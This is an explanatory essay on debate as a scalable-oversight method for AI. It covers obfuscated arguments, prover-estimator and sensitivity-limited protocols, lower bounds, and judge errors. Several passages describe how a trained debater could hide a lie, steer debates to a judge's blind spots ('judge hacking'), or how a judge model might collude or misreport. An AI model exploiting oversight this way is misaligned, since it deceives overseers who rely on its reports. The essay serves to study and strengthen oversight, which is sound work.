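Claims also help with the other difficulties of feature debate. Alice no longer loses when she has forty weak facts and Bob has two strong ones. She can state the total strength of her facts and defend that total by halving, as she would defend a count. When Bob brings up the failed bearing, she can say in one sentence that the engineers replaced it, and leave him to dispute one of the three documents.

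The last column of the table gives the chance that Bob catches a lie by guessing, if Alice has misstated only one fact.

| What Alice claims about 1,000 facts | Facts she must reveal if she can't make claims | Challenges if she can | Chance that a guess catches her |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them hold | 1,000 | 1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| More than half hold (she lists 501) | 501 | 1 | 1 in 501 |
| An odd number hold | 1,000 | 10 | About 1 in 1,000 |
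| Their strengths add up to a given total | 1,000 | 10 | About 1 in 1,000 |

In each case the judge checks a single fact, plus some simple arithmetic in the last two. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove in *Debate is efficient with your time* that if debates of reasonable length can settle a class of questions, the number of bits the judge needs to read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. For a question of a million bits, that can be about 20.

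The judge can't get by with reading much less than that. If she reads 20 bits, choosing each one based on those before it, she can look at no more than about a million places across all possible debates. If the answer depends on a million switches and she would never look at one of them, flipping that switch would change the correct answer without changing her verdict. Letting her choose at random what to read, and be wrong up to a third of the time, would reduce the number of bits she needs by at most about three. These figures assume all-powerful debaters.

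Recursive argument, then, clearly allows a shorter debate than showing facts does, but it makes the judge depend on Bob. A thousand inspection records prove that the bolts are tight even if Bob is incompetent or not paying attention, whereas Alice's claim proves it only if he would have found a loose one. Bob now has to go through the bolts instead of the judge, which is no less work.

How much this matters depends on how Alice builds her case. Li and colleagues measure it by fractional block sensitivity, which is high when a few wrong subclaims can flip a conclusion. For a claim that all of n things are true, it equals n, and if only one is false, Bob has one chance in n of finding it by guessing. Suppose instead that a conclusion holds if most published papers support it, and Alice says that two thirds of them do. If the conclusion is false, she must have wrongly counted at least a sixth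 of all the papers. Bob can find one of those at least a quarter of the time by picking at random from her two thirds. If she had claimed only 50 papers out of 99, one wrong paper could overturn her conclusion, and his chance of finding it could be as low as 1 in 50.

A good but imperfect opponent leaves the judge with some doubt. Suppose the judge starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that all the bolts are tight, and expects Alice to claim they are whether or not it is true. If Bob finds a loose bolt 80 per cent of the time when there is one, his silence raises the judge's confidence in Alice's claim to 83 per cent, whereas the 1,000 records would have raised it to 100 per cent.

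## Can the opponent find the false step?

The judge could learn something from Bob's silence about the bolts because he had a good chance of finding a loose one. If he had had no chance, she would have stayed at 50 per cent. This problem rarely arises in economists' models of disclosure, because the parties know which documents they hold and what each one proves. But a debater has to work out his refutations, and with limited computing power he may know that a claim is false and still be unable to say where the argument for it goes wrong.

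### A flaw that nobody can locate

It can be easy to show that a number is not prime and very hard to find its factors. For any prime p above 2, dividing 2^(p−1) by p leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2^90 by 91 leaves 64, so 91 is not prime, but the calculation doesn't show that its factors are 7 and 13. This kind of test is also quick for RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes, but nobody has published a practical way to find its factors.

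In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano use the number RSA-2048 to illustrate what they call an obfuscated argument. Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime. A number that isn't prime must have a factor no larger than its square root, so she claims that there is no factor in the lower half of that range and none in the upper half. Bob has run a quick primality test and knows that one of these claims is false, but he can't tell which. Whichever half he challenges, Alice splits it again. If he could pick the right half every time, he would reach a factor in about a thousand challenges, which would give him a fast way to factor the number. Instead he has to guess, and the debate almost certainly ends at a number that isn't a factor, so Alice wins.

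A refutation of Alice's claim exists, and the judge could check it with one division. But neither Bob nor anyone else has it, so refutability fails. Like a seller whose product was never graded, Bob has no evidence to show, so the judge can no longer treat his silence as an admission that the claim is true.

The judge can't solve this by siding with Bob whenever he insists that a long argument must contain a mistake, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about an honest argument. Either way, the judge sees a complicated argument that one debater calls trustworthy and the other says contains a flaw he can't find. Checking a few steps hardly helps. If one of 1,000 steps is false, a judge who checks 20 at random has a 2 per cent chance of finding it.

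Barnes and Christiano don't expect factoring itself to cause trouble in a real debate, because the honest debater could explain that factors are known to be hard to find. They ran into the problem when people debated physics questions, such as what happens to a floating iceberg or a train on a circular track. They believe they can build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they studied. The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that would probably be true if her answer were right and has about a 50% chance of being true if her answer is wrong. She argues that the subclaim is true and supports her answer, then repeats the process. She doesn't know which of her subclaims are false, so questioning her won't reveal them.

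Honest arguments on the same questions were also long and fragile. One had about 30 subclaims when less than half of it was written out, and the judge would have needed to be at least 99 per cent confident to rule correctly on some of the last steps. Experts often have good reason to be sure of an answer that they couldn't justify to a layperson in such steps. Their confidence may rest on concepts and experience that the steps leave out, and those concepts may not help them find a mistake in someone else's step-by-step argument.

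*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, a research plan from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists a solution to this problem as one of the conditions for relying on debate. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument if it is small enough for a random search to find any flaw, or robust enough to be wrong only if it has many flaws. Later protocols rely on one of these two properties.

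### Writing out every step

Alice can't hide a flaw from Bob if she has to write out her whole argument in steps that he can check. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues turn this into a guarantee by using cross-examination, in which Bob disputes one written step and the judge rules on that step alone. Where a step depends on human judgement, Alice predicts what a person would say. For a calculation of T steps, the honest side's work grows about as fast as T log T, which is little more than the calculation itself takes. If Alice lied, she would lose even with unlimited computing power.

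The debaters don't need instructions for the task in advance. Alice can propose her own solution and justify it, as long as a person with enough time could check the whole justification.

Human answers vary, so in another version of the protocol Alice predicts how often people would say yes. Suppose she is reviewing studies of caffeine and learning, and leaves one out because its methods are flawed. She predicts that three quarters of people would agree that they are flawed. If Bob disputes the prediction, the judge asks a sample of people, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to three quarters.

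Small errors in these predictions could add up over a long calculation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that if no prediction is off by more than δ, the probability of the final answer changes by less than Kδ, for some constant K. The number of people the judge must ask grows with K², so the method saves effort only if K is well below the square root of T. A conclusion that needs 1,000 separate judgements to all go one way has a K of about 1,000, which is far too high. Even with K equal to 1, the protocol's formula, taken literally, requires about 20 million human answers to settle one disputed step, although the proof is about how that number grows and not about the smallest sample that would work.

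A more basic limit is the length of the written argument. An AI system might answer a question in 1,000 steps, each of which would take another 1,000 steps to justify to a person, so the full justification would have a million steps. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post by the protocol's designers, considers debating this justification in two stages. Alice lists her 1,000 steps, Bob challenges one, and she expands only that one, so she writes 2,000 steps in total. But she can fill the first list with claims that neither of them knows how to evaluate, exactly one of which is false. To find it, Bob would have to expand all 1,000, which brings the total back to a million.

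The post suggests letting Bob test whether Alice can know the kind of thing she claims to know. In the factoring debate, he could multiply two primes and challenge her to find a factor of the product. If she can't, the judge has reason to doubt her claims about where RSA-2048 has no factors. This works only if Bob can construct similar problems whose answers only he knows, and the designers found cases where he can't.

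### Estimates in place of challenges

Bob can sometimes defeat an obfuscated argument without finding the flaw, if he can say accurately how uncertain he is. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Alice splits her claim as before, but Bob now estimates how likely the subclaims are to be true, separately and in combination, instead of picking one to challenge. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether his estimate for it is too high or too low.

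Suppose Alice has split a false claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Under the original rules, Bob would pick a true one nine times in ten. Under the new rules, he can say that exactly one is false and that it is equally likely to be any of them, which gives each a 90 per cent chance of being true. Suppose the judge settles the next step. If Alice says that 90 per cent is too low, she gains 0.1 when her chosen subclaim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. It is true nine times in ten, so on average she gains nothing, and the same holds if she says "too high". She can gain on average only by knowing something about the flaw that Bob's estimates don't reflect.

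In a longer debate, Bob's later estimates replace the judge's ruling until the last round. Alice gains if she correctly predicts how they will differ from his earlier ones. She also earns a payment at the start that depends on how likely Bob considers her answer. If he estimates well, she earns more by answering correctly.

This makes an honest Alice's task harder. Suppose all ten subclaims are true, but a dishonest Bob again says that exactly one is false. He gives the main claim, which is true, a probability of zero, but his probability for each subclaim is off by only ten percentage points, so Alice has very little error to point to in the next round. To compensate, the protocol multiplies the stakes by a fixed number ρ in every round. This works for Alice if her argument is ρ-stable, meaning that if the probability of each subclaim is off by at most ε, the probability of the conclusion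 is off by at most ρε. The value of ρ is 10 for ten subclaims that must all be true, and about 4 for a claim that most papers support a finding when two thirds of them do.

Stability matters only for accepting true claims. If Alice lies with an unstable argument, a good enough Bob can still stop her from gaining from the lie. But an honest Alice who can find only unstable arguments will also lose, even when both debaters know that she is right.

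The guarantee is that, given a set of questions and a fixed strategy for Alice, Bob has a strategy that limits her average reward for lying. If training reaches a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player (here Alice) commits to a strategy and the other responds to it, she should therefore answer all but a small fraction of the questions correctly. She may still get away with a lie on any particular question. Bob responds to Alice's strategy, so his own may have to change whenever hers does.

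Bob's task also grows quickly with the number of subclaims, q, because he has to assign a probability to every combination of true and false answers. The bound on his computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), which is about 33,000 for five subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof constructs his estimates by starting with all combinations equally likely and correcting the estimates whenever a test Alice could run distinguishes them from the true answers. Nobody can run this procedure, because each correction requires the true answers. The proof therefore shows only that a modest-sized Bob exists, and training would have to find him another way.

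The protocol's first version, from June 2025, defined stability using the probability of each subclaim given the earlier ones, and its main theorem did not hold under that definition. Chen, Li and Xun found the mistake and corrected it by using each subclaim's overall probability instead. They are now coauthors of the paper.

Barnes did not think the first version solved her original examples. In a reply to Brown-Cohen and Irving's online summary, *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), she wrote that the difficulty had always been telling honest arguments from obfuscated ones, since a judge can easily avoid being fooled by rejecting everything suspicious. She also objected that the stability condition excluded any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct. The corrected condition doesn't exclude such a proof outright, but ρ then equals the number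 of steps, and the protocol saves almost nothing. Brown-Cohen and Irving accept that they have not shown that most questions have stable arguments. In the same discussion, Irving said that the approach requires Bob to know what Alice knows, which may fail if she is a stronger or very different model.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train small language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, to play this game on reading-comprehension questions. The smallest estimator's accuracy fluctuated around 60 per cent without clearly improving, and the provers often produced subclaims that had little to do with the claim being supported. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way training adjusts a model. They also acknowledge the limits of small models and shallow debates, and they did not test obfuscated arguments, so their result is little evidence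 of whether the protocol would stop a capable liar.

### Penalising fragile arguments

Bob may not need to estimate anything if he can reject an argument for depending too heavily on a few subclaims. Li and colleagues build their protocol on this idea. The debaters agree in advance on a limit ρ, a number of rounds d and a rule for combining answers, such as a majority vote. The debate then runs as follows:

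1. Alice answers the question.
2. She splits it into q subclaims and says whether each is true. If her answers to the subclaims don't imply her main answer under the agreed rule, she loses.
3. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to mistakes in those answers. If the result is above ρ, she loses.
4. Otherwise, he draws one subclaim at random, using probabilities that come from the same calculation, and Alice has to defend her answer to it in the same way.
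5. After d rounds, the judge answers the last subclaim. Alice wins if the judge agrees with her.

The measure in the third step is fractional block sensitivity. Call a set of Alice's answers a sensitive block if reversing all of them would change her conclusion. Give each sensitive block B a weight w_B of zero or more, so that for every subclaim i, the weights of the blocks containing i add up to at most 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the largest possible total weight:

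maximise Σ w_B, subject to Σ w_B ≤ 1 over the blocks B that contain i, for every i.

This is a linear program, a problem of finding the largest or smallest value of a sum under constraints that are also sums. Every linear program has a partner, called its dual, with the same optimal value. Here the dual gives each subclaim i a weight t_i of zero or more, so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1, and makes the total as small as possible:

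minimise Σ t_i, subject to Σ t_i ≥ 1 over the subclaims i in B, for every sensitive block B.

Bob draws subclaim i with probability equal to its weight t_i divided by the total weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, the answers she got wrong form a sensitive block, because correcting them would change the conclusion. Their weights add up to at least 1. Bob therefore draws a wrong answer with probability at least 1 divided by the total weight, even if he doesn't know which answers are wrong. This probability is at least 1/ρ if Alice's argument passed the sensitivity check.

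In Li and colleagues' example, a claim is decided by a majority of published papers. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 support the claim. If most papers do not support it, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 are wrong. Every sensitive block therefore contains at least 17 of the 66, and Bob can give each of those 66 a weight of 1/17 and ignore the other 33 papers. The weights add up to 66/17, or about 3.9, and one draw catches a false answer at least 17 times in 66, or about 26 per cent of the time. If Bob made 17 independent draws, the probability that they all missed would be at most about 0.6 per cent.

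| Papers Alice says support the claim | Fewest that must be wrong if she is lying | Sensitivity | Chance that one draw finds a wrong one | Passes a limit of 4? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 51% | Yes |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 26% | Yes |
| 60 | 11 | 5.5 | 18% | No |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 2% | No |

Without the limit, a dishonest Alice would do best to claim 50 papers and hide one mistake among them. With a limit of 4, this loses immediately, even though Bob doesn't know which paper is false. To pass the check, she must claim more support, which means telling more lies, and more lies are easier to find.

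Because of the weights, Bob also checks the more important subclaims more often. Suppose the conclusion also requires that all the papers measured the same thing. An error in that subclaim alone would overturn the conclusion, so it gets a weight of 1, while each of the 66 papers keeps its weight of 1/17. Bob now draws the measurement subclaim 20 per cent of the time and each paper about 1 per cent of the time. The sensitivity is 83/17, or about 4.9, so Alice would need a higher limit or stronger support from the papers.

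If the judge can't decide whether a paper supports the claim, Alice splits that question too. With a sensitivity of at most 4 in each of three rounds, a false claim leads to a false last step at least once in 4³, or 64, debates. With 99 subclaims at each split, the full tree has 99³, or 970,299, last steps. If Alice could hide a single false answer at every split, a random path would find the false last step only once in that many debates.

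A 1-in-64 chance of exposure would deter Alice only if she stood to lose at least 63 times what an unnoticed lie would gain her. Li and colleagues therefore run the debate many times, and about 300 runs give a 99 per cent chance of catching a false claim. They assume that the judge always answers the last step correctly. If human judges made independent mistakes in 1 per cent of runs, an honest Alice would get through all 300 only about 5 per cent of the time, so the designers would have to allow her some losses.

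This protocol covers the same class of problems as prover-estimator debate, because stability and bounded fractional block sensitivity are the same condition. Its guarantees are stronger because they hold for each question, not only on average, and because honest play is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Bob also doesn't need a new strategy each time Alice changes hers.

In the terms of disclosure theory, the protocol ensures that Bob always has something to show. Even without the paper that would refute Alice, he can show that her case depends on a single paper, and the judge can confirm this by arithmetic. Once Bob accepts the structure of her argument, any flaw in it must be widespread enough for random checks to find, so repeated checks that find nothing count in her favour. The drawback is that the argument for a true claim is sometimes fragile. If exactly 50 of the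 99 papers support the claim, Alice is right but loses unless she can find a sturdier argument. She also has to know the correct answer to every subclaim she might have to defend.

### What the lower bound rules out

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better on the same arguments without knowing more about how people judge. The result holds even if Bob is honest and works with the judge, and the two of them can see Alice's entire tree of subclaims and question her as much as they like. The proof assumes that Bob and the judge treat human judgement as a black box, so they can learn a person's answer to a question only by asking the person.

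The example of the 99 papers shows why this is so restrictive. Suppose that in one world Alice is right about all 66 papers, and in another, 17 of them, chosen at random, don't support the claim. She says the same thing in both. A checker who examines one paper can tell the worlds apart only if that paper is one of the 17, so the chance of success is at most 17 in 66. Bob has exactly this chance when he follows the protocol. The first linear program describes the best way to hide a flaw, its dual describes the best way to search for one, and the two have the same value.

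With d levels of subclaims, each with a sensitivity of at least ρ, the same reasoning gives ρ^d. For any checker who asks m questions, there is a second world in which the correct answer is reversed but the checker's chance of accepting Alice's claim differs from that in the first by at most m/ρ^d. To be right 90 per cent of the time in both worlds, the checker must ask at least 0.8 × ρ^d questions. With three levels, that is 52 questions if ρ is 4 and about 776,000 if ρ is 99. The bound assumes that no question appears twice at the bottom of the tree, since a checker could otherwise reuse the answer.

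These figures include questions that Bob answers himself by predicting what a person would say. The bound therefore doesn't contradict doubly-efficient debate, in which a person may judge only one step but Bob has to work through all of them. It sets a minimum on the debaters' work, however rarely they consult a human.

To get past this limit, a protocol would need to use some structure in the answers. This is possible in mathematics, where the theorem IP = PSPACE shows that a weak checker can verify an enormous calculation by questioning a single untrusted prover, but the method relies on knowing exactly how the calculation works. Applying it to human judgement would more or less require reading the code that produces people's opinions, which Li and colleagues consider implausible. They leave open whether a milder assumption would help, or whether Bob could make better use of his ability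 to solve the same problems as Alice.

Long mathematical arguments are especially fragile because one false step can ruin a proof, but they don't have to depend on human judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check, and keep debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. Barnes and Christiano's physics arguments fit neither category well because they were long chains of reasoning in ordinary language.

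### Checking one AI system without an opponent

All these protocols need an honest and capable opponent to catch a lie. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) replaces the opponent with random checks. In one of its protocols, an AI system records every question it referred to human judgement during its calculation, along with the answers. It commits to this record with a cryptographic fingerprint, so that it can't change an entry later, and proves that the recorded answers lead to its conclusion. The judge then checks a few randomly chosen entries.

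This works if the calculation is robust, meaning its result stays the same if up to a fraction ε of the answers change. A false result then requires more than that fraction of false answers, and a number of checks proportional to 1/ε will probably find one. With the 99 papers, a random check finds one of the 17 false answers 17 per cent of the time, while Bob, who checks only the papers that Alice counted, finds one 26 per cent of the time. Chen and colleagues argue that conclusions based on human judgement should be robust anyway, because people make mistakes. Designers could also add robustness by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer.

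Chen and colleagues can't extend the method to every calculation. They explain that earlier work by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan rules this out, because a judge would have to check every answer if any one of them could change the result. But they find a second case that works, in which the answers follow a simple algebraic pattern and the judge needs only one query. This shows how much a protocol could gain from structure inside the black box.

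*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) avoids the cryptography by relying on the checkers' control of the computer that runs the AI system. They save the system's state before asking a question and restore it before asking the next, so the system can't adjust one answer to fit another. The protection fails if the system can store information where rewinding doesn't erase it. In a trial that used an image classifier in place of human judgement, the checker made a median of about 76 queries, even for calculations that would have taken up to 67 million. The savings exceeded the extra work of checking only in calculations with more than about seven million queries. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) adds a method for checking an AI system's work when the supporting material is confidential.

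The protocols of Chen and colleagues and of Guan and colleagues both start from a complete description of the calculation. In a recursive debate, however, Alice can wait until Bob challenges a claim before deciding how to split it, and she never has to write out the parts he doesn't challenge.

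## Is the last step a fact or a judgement?

If Bob finds the false step, he wins the debate only if the judge then rules correctly on it. She is very unlikely to rule wrongly if the step is a simple division. But debates can also end on what a sentence means or whether an inspector was careless. In the theory, all of these are queries to the same judgement oracle.

### What a leaf step can prove

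| Leaf step | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Revealing a pixel | The pixel's colour | What the picture shows |
| Dividing 9 by 3 | 9 is not prime | Nothing, if the dispute was about 9 |
| Running a program on one input | Its output for that input | Whether that output is the right one |
| A formal proof that Lean accepts | The formal theorem follows from the axioms | Whether the theorem says what the debater claims |
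| Matching a quotation to its source | The words occur there | What they mean, and whether they are true |
| A human or model judgement | What the judge thinks | Whether the judge is right |

Revealing a pixel, dividing, running a program and checking a formal proof are mechanical checks that give the same result whoever carries them out. They often settle a narrower question than the one the debaters disagree about. In the trial by Guan and colleagues, an image classifier guessed a handwritten digit from six revealed pixels. The pixels were genuine, but inferring the digit from them was the classifier's judgement, which the protocol treated as correct.

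Comparing an answer with an official answer key also relies on experts' judgement, even if the judge believes she is checking a fact. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions. For 16 of them, the official answer was wrong or made no physical sense.

A formal proof is both hard evidence and a recursive argument. Someone who has a proof can withhold it, but barring a bug in the checker, nobody can produce an accepted proof of something that doesn't follow from the axioms. The proof also supports its conclusion with smaller claims, down to steps that follow by a fixed rule, much as Alice supported her count of primes. But a computer checks every step of a formal proof, so the judge doesn't need Bob to pick one, and it doesn't matter how fragile the argument is or how well a flaw is hidden.

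The computer can't check the translation into formal language. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) note in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that a formal theorem may not match the informal claim it came from. Alice might prove in Lean that a girder with certain dimensions can bear a certain load, but Lean can't check whether the real girder has those dimensions. Small mismatches arise even when nobody is trying to mislead. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used Lean to formalise their main theorem about noisy human judges, and the formal protocol differs from the printed one in a few details, including its constants. They advise readers who are unsure to trust the formal version.

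Software can confirm that a quotation matches its source, but debaters can still disagree about what it means. Suppose page 212 reads "Crack in girder 4, monitor." Alice says this means the girder is weakening, while Bob says these inspectors write "crack" for any line in the paint. Bob might quote a glossary from page 9, but they can then argue about whether it applies to page 212. However many quotations they exchange, the judge may still have to decide how to read one.

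In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe running into this problem in 2019. Their debaters could label a piece of text and refer back to it, and the judge could trust that the label stood for exactly those words. But arguments were limited to 250 characters, so a dishonest debater could later claim to have meant whatever was most convenient. They responded by letting the opponent question copies of the debater as she was when she made the statement. The copies couldn't communicate with one another, so they would probably give different answers if she hadn't settled on a meaning by then.

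Shifting meanings mislead the judge more when the judge sees only the leaf step. Suppose Alice argues that a bridge is safe because all its girders are sound and a bridge with sound girders is safe. In the first subclaim "sound" means free of visible cracks, and in the second it means able to carry a full load. Each subclaim is true under its own meaning of "sound", so Bob loses whichever one he challenges. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) points out that prover-estimator debate has no protection against this trick, whereas cross-examination does.

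Some leaf steps have no factual answer that better measurement could reveal. If the debate ends on whether a contract clause is fair, the considered opinion of sensible people may be the best standard available. Zhang and colleagues observe that formal analyses of debate treat every human answer as defining what is correct. That is reasonable for the contract clause but not for the girder, which will break or hold regardless of what the judge thinks.

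### One bad leaf

When Alice claimed that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, she lost because the judge could see that 9 is not prime. Now suppose that the judge believes 9 is prime and is right about the other 15 numbers.

Alice claims seven again and splits her counts as before, so that the whole error ends up on 9. Every other count she gives is true. Bob knows exactly where the lie is but has no winning move. He loses if he challenges a true count, because Alice is right, and he loses if he follows the error to 9, because the judge is wrong about 9.

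An honest Alice who claims six can also lose, because a dishonest Bob can steer the debate to 9 by the same route. She says that 9 is not prime and the judge rules against her, so the judge's error at this one leaf breaks both soundness and completeness.

This judge is right about 94 per cent of the numbers. If the leaf step were picked at random, she would face the number 9 in one debate out of 16, but a debater who knows she misjudges 9 can steer every debate to it. In the debate about primes up to 2^300, one misjudged number would do the same harm, even though her average accuracy would be indistinguishable from perfect. High average accuracy is therefore not enough, and the judge has to be right about every leaf that a liar could steer the debate to and benefit from.

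Alice needn't plan any of this, because training that rewards wins will reinforce whatever leads the judge to make mistakes. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) similarly argues that when AI systems do research, optimisation concentrates their errors among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) uses the term "judge hacking" for AI systems learning to exploit people's biases and prior beliefs.

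How much harm a few bad leaves do depends on the form of the argument. Suppose the judge would misjudge a random 1 per cent of bolts, and both debaters know which ones. If exactly one of 1,000 bolts is loose and Alice claims that all of them are tight, Bob can point to the loose one, and there is only a 1 per cent chance that the judge would call it tight. But if all the bolts are tight, a dishonest Bob can defeat Alice's true claim by pointing to any bolt that the judge would call loose, and the chance that there is at least one is more than 99.99 per cent.

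Arguments that rest on many separate pieces of evidence are less vulnerable to the judge's mistakes. In the example of the 99 papers, Alice says that 66 support her claim, and at least 17 of those must be wrong if the claim is false. Suppose the judge would wrongly accept five of the 17. The other 12 would still expose Alice, so a random draw would catch her 18 per cent of the time instead of 26 per cent. She would be sure to escape only if the judge were wrong about all 17. Li and colleagues advise suspicion of any argument that is very sensitive to single pieces of evidence and relies on fuzzy human judgement at each step. They designed their limit on sensitivity to help Bob find lies, but it also reduces the harm from the judge's own mistakes.

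### Random and systematic errors

Asking more judges reduces random errors, but it makes a common mistake more likely to win the vote. If each judge has an independent 80 per cent chance of answering correctly, a majority of eleven is right about 99 per cent of the time. But if 80 per cent of people would wrongly say that 91 is prime, a majority of eleven would be wrong about 99 per cent of the time.

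The guarantee that Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove for noisy judges covers only small errors. They assume that errors of at most δ in the answers shift the final probability by less than Kδ (a Lipschitz condition). A judge who is certain that 9 is prime is off by 1 on that question. Even if K is only 5, the limit on the shift is 5, which rules nothing out because a probability can't change by more than 1. Being right about every other number doesn't help, because δ measures the largest error rather than the average.

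Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what debate can achieve when the oracle answers some questions wrongly. They suggest two versions of the problem. In the first, the errors are limited in number but may fall anywhere, and in the second, they fall at random. The example of the number 9 shows that exact counting fails in the first version after a single error, and the bolts example shows that random errors can defeat a true claim in the second.

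*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from UK AISI, proposes a partial answer. Bob may overrule the judge, but only on a small share ε of all questions, and he must fix the rule for choosing them in advance. If the judge is wrong on at most that share, an honest Bob can overrule her exactly where she errs. But a dishonest Bob can overrule her where she is right, so Alice needs an argument that holds under any such set of changes. The post argues that, with unlimited computing power on both sides, Alice wins if and only if she has such an argument.

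Suppose Bob may overrule the judge on one number out of 16. If Alice claims there are at least seven primes, Bob overrules the judge on 9 and wins. If Alice claims at least five, she wins, because there are six primes and Bob can remove only one. But she can no longer defend any exact count, even the correct one, because Bob can always change the total by one. The rule protects against the judge's errors by giving up the claims that those errors could have overturned.

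It is also unclear which set of questions ε should be a share of. The post contrasts the questions people ordinarily get with the ones trained debaters bring them. If a judge is wrong about 9 but right about every other number up to a million, the error rate across those numbers is one in a million. But if Alice has learned to steer every debate to 9, the error rate on the questions put to the judge is 100 per cent. Researchers can observe which questions trained debaters bring, but it is still an assumption that the judge is right about nearly all of them. One reader objected that if Bob sets his rule after seeing the main question, he could reject everything that bears on it, since that would still be a tiny share of all possible questions.

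Zhang and colleagues allow for mistakes by the checker in their calculation. In their example, an organiser reviews an AI system's conference schedule, which supposedly has no clashes. She lists every requirement herself and checks one at random in each round, so the AI system can't influence what she checks. She rejects the schedule if any check fails. If there are 20 requirements and she carries out each check correctly with probability c, a schedule with a clash passes a round with probability at most 1 − c/20.

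| Chance that she carries out a check correctly | Passes needed to limit wrong acceptance to 5% | Guaranteed chance of accepting a good schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66 | 0.1% |
| 99.9% | 59 | 94% |

Careless checking barely changes the number of passes she needs, but it ruins the guarantee for good schedules, which must pass dozens of checks without a single false alarm. The probability c must also hold for every check she might face, whatever the AI system has just told her. For the judge who believes 9 is prime, c is zero at 9, and accuracy on other checks can't make up for that.

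Making the last step smaller doesn't guarantee a reliable ruling either. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. Judges flagged some invalid arguments, but their rulings on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

### What a safety case would have to assume

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. UK AISI has sketched one for an AI agent that does research for an AI company inside an isolated data centre, after debate training has taught it to be honest. One key assumption is that human judges' answers reward the correct side reliably enough across the questions they have to settle.

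The sketch has a model imitate the human judges, so the assumption is that both people's systematic errors and the model's systematic departures from what people would say are limited. UK AISI is not much concerned about random errors, which it expects to average out over training.

Trial debates could provide evidence about how reliably people judge. In mathematics, researchers could compare the verdicts with known answers, though success there might not carry over to other fields. Where nobody knows the answer, they could only check that the verdicts look reasonable and show no known bias. The sketch doesn't settle how much systematic error would be too much. UK AISI's main worry about the model that imitates human judges is that it might deliberately misreport their judgement, perhaps in collusion with the agent in training. The model doesn't need superhuman abilities, so tests might show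 that it is incapable of this.

UK AISI also makes the assumption easier to satisfy by limiting the agent to technical questions about AI research and excluding value judgements, because people should have less systematic bias on such questions. Debaters might also be allowed to block kinds of claims that people tend to misjudge. Even so, UK AISI expects good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case to establish.

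The sketch allows the agent some errors, but it requires a setting in which a few bad actions can't cause a disaster, and it treats each remaining error as though the agent had chosen it to do the most harm. This is sensible because a system trained to win will have learned where its judges go wrong. It also limits what the argument can support, because a judge with one exploitable blind spot might be tolerable if people can discard the agent's work, but not if the agent's first serious mistake is irreversible.

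### Model judges and easy questions

If a model stands in for the human judge, it may make mistakes where a person would have no trouble. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8 per cent when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

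The lower figure is the better guide to a debate in which Alice can choose how to word the last step, because she would look for wording that the judge gets wrong. The judge is also meant to be weaker than the debaters, and weaker models did far worse. One of them scored 18.6 per cent on the consistency measure, even though it nearly always got a right answer within four attempts.

These figures exaggerate how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues started from questions that at least one model had already got wrong. But a debater trying to hide a lie would also choose questions that models get wrong. The test involved no debates, so it doesn't show how often an opponent's explanation would have corrected the model.

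Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. A model judge may therefore be more dependable on whether a paragraph mentions a crack than on whether a photograph shows one. Chen and colleagues suggest rephrasing a question to add redundancy. That could help with this kind of inconsistency, since each of the five best models got at least one right answer within four attempts at every group of related questions. However, the designers, not the debaters, would have to choose the wordings.

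### Claims with no leaf step

Some claims can't be broken down into anything the judge can check. For example, the company that runs the bridge says that its private sensor data show no unusual movement, a laboratory tested the only sample of the original steel and destroyed it, and Alice says that the bridge will last another 20 years. Alice can split any of these into subclaims, but if each branch ends in something that only she has seen, or that nobody has, the judge still can't tell whether the claim is true, as with the coin that nobody uncovers.

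Barnes and colleagues ran into a mild case of this problem with a question about slinkies, the coiled spring toys. Videos clearly showed what a slinky does, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could easily find a convincing explanation of why. The researchers avoided such questions because they don't expect debate to work when a debater's only argument is that she has empirical evidence she can't explain. The video would make a good last step in the argument if the judge could watch it.

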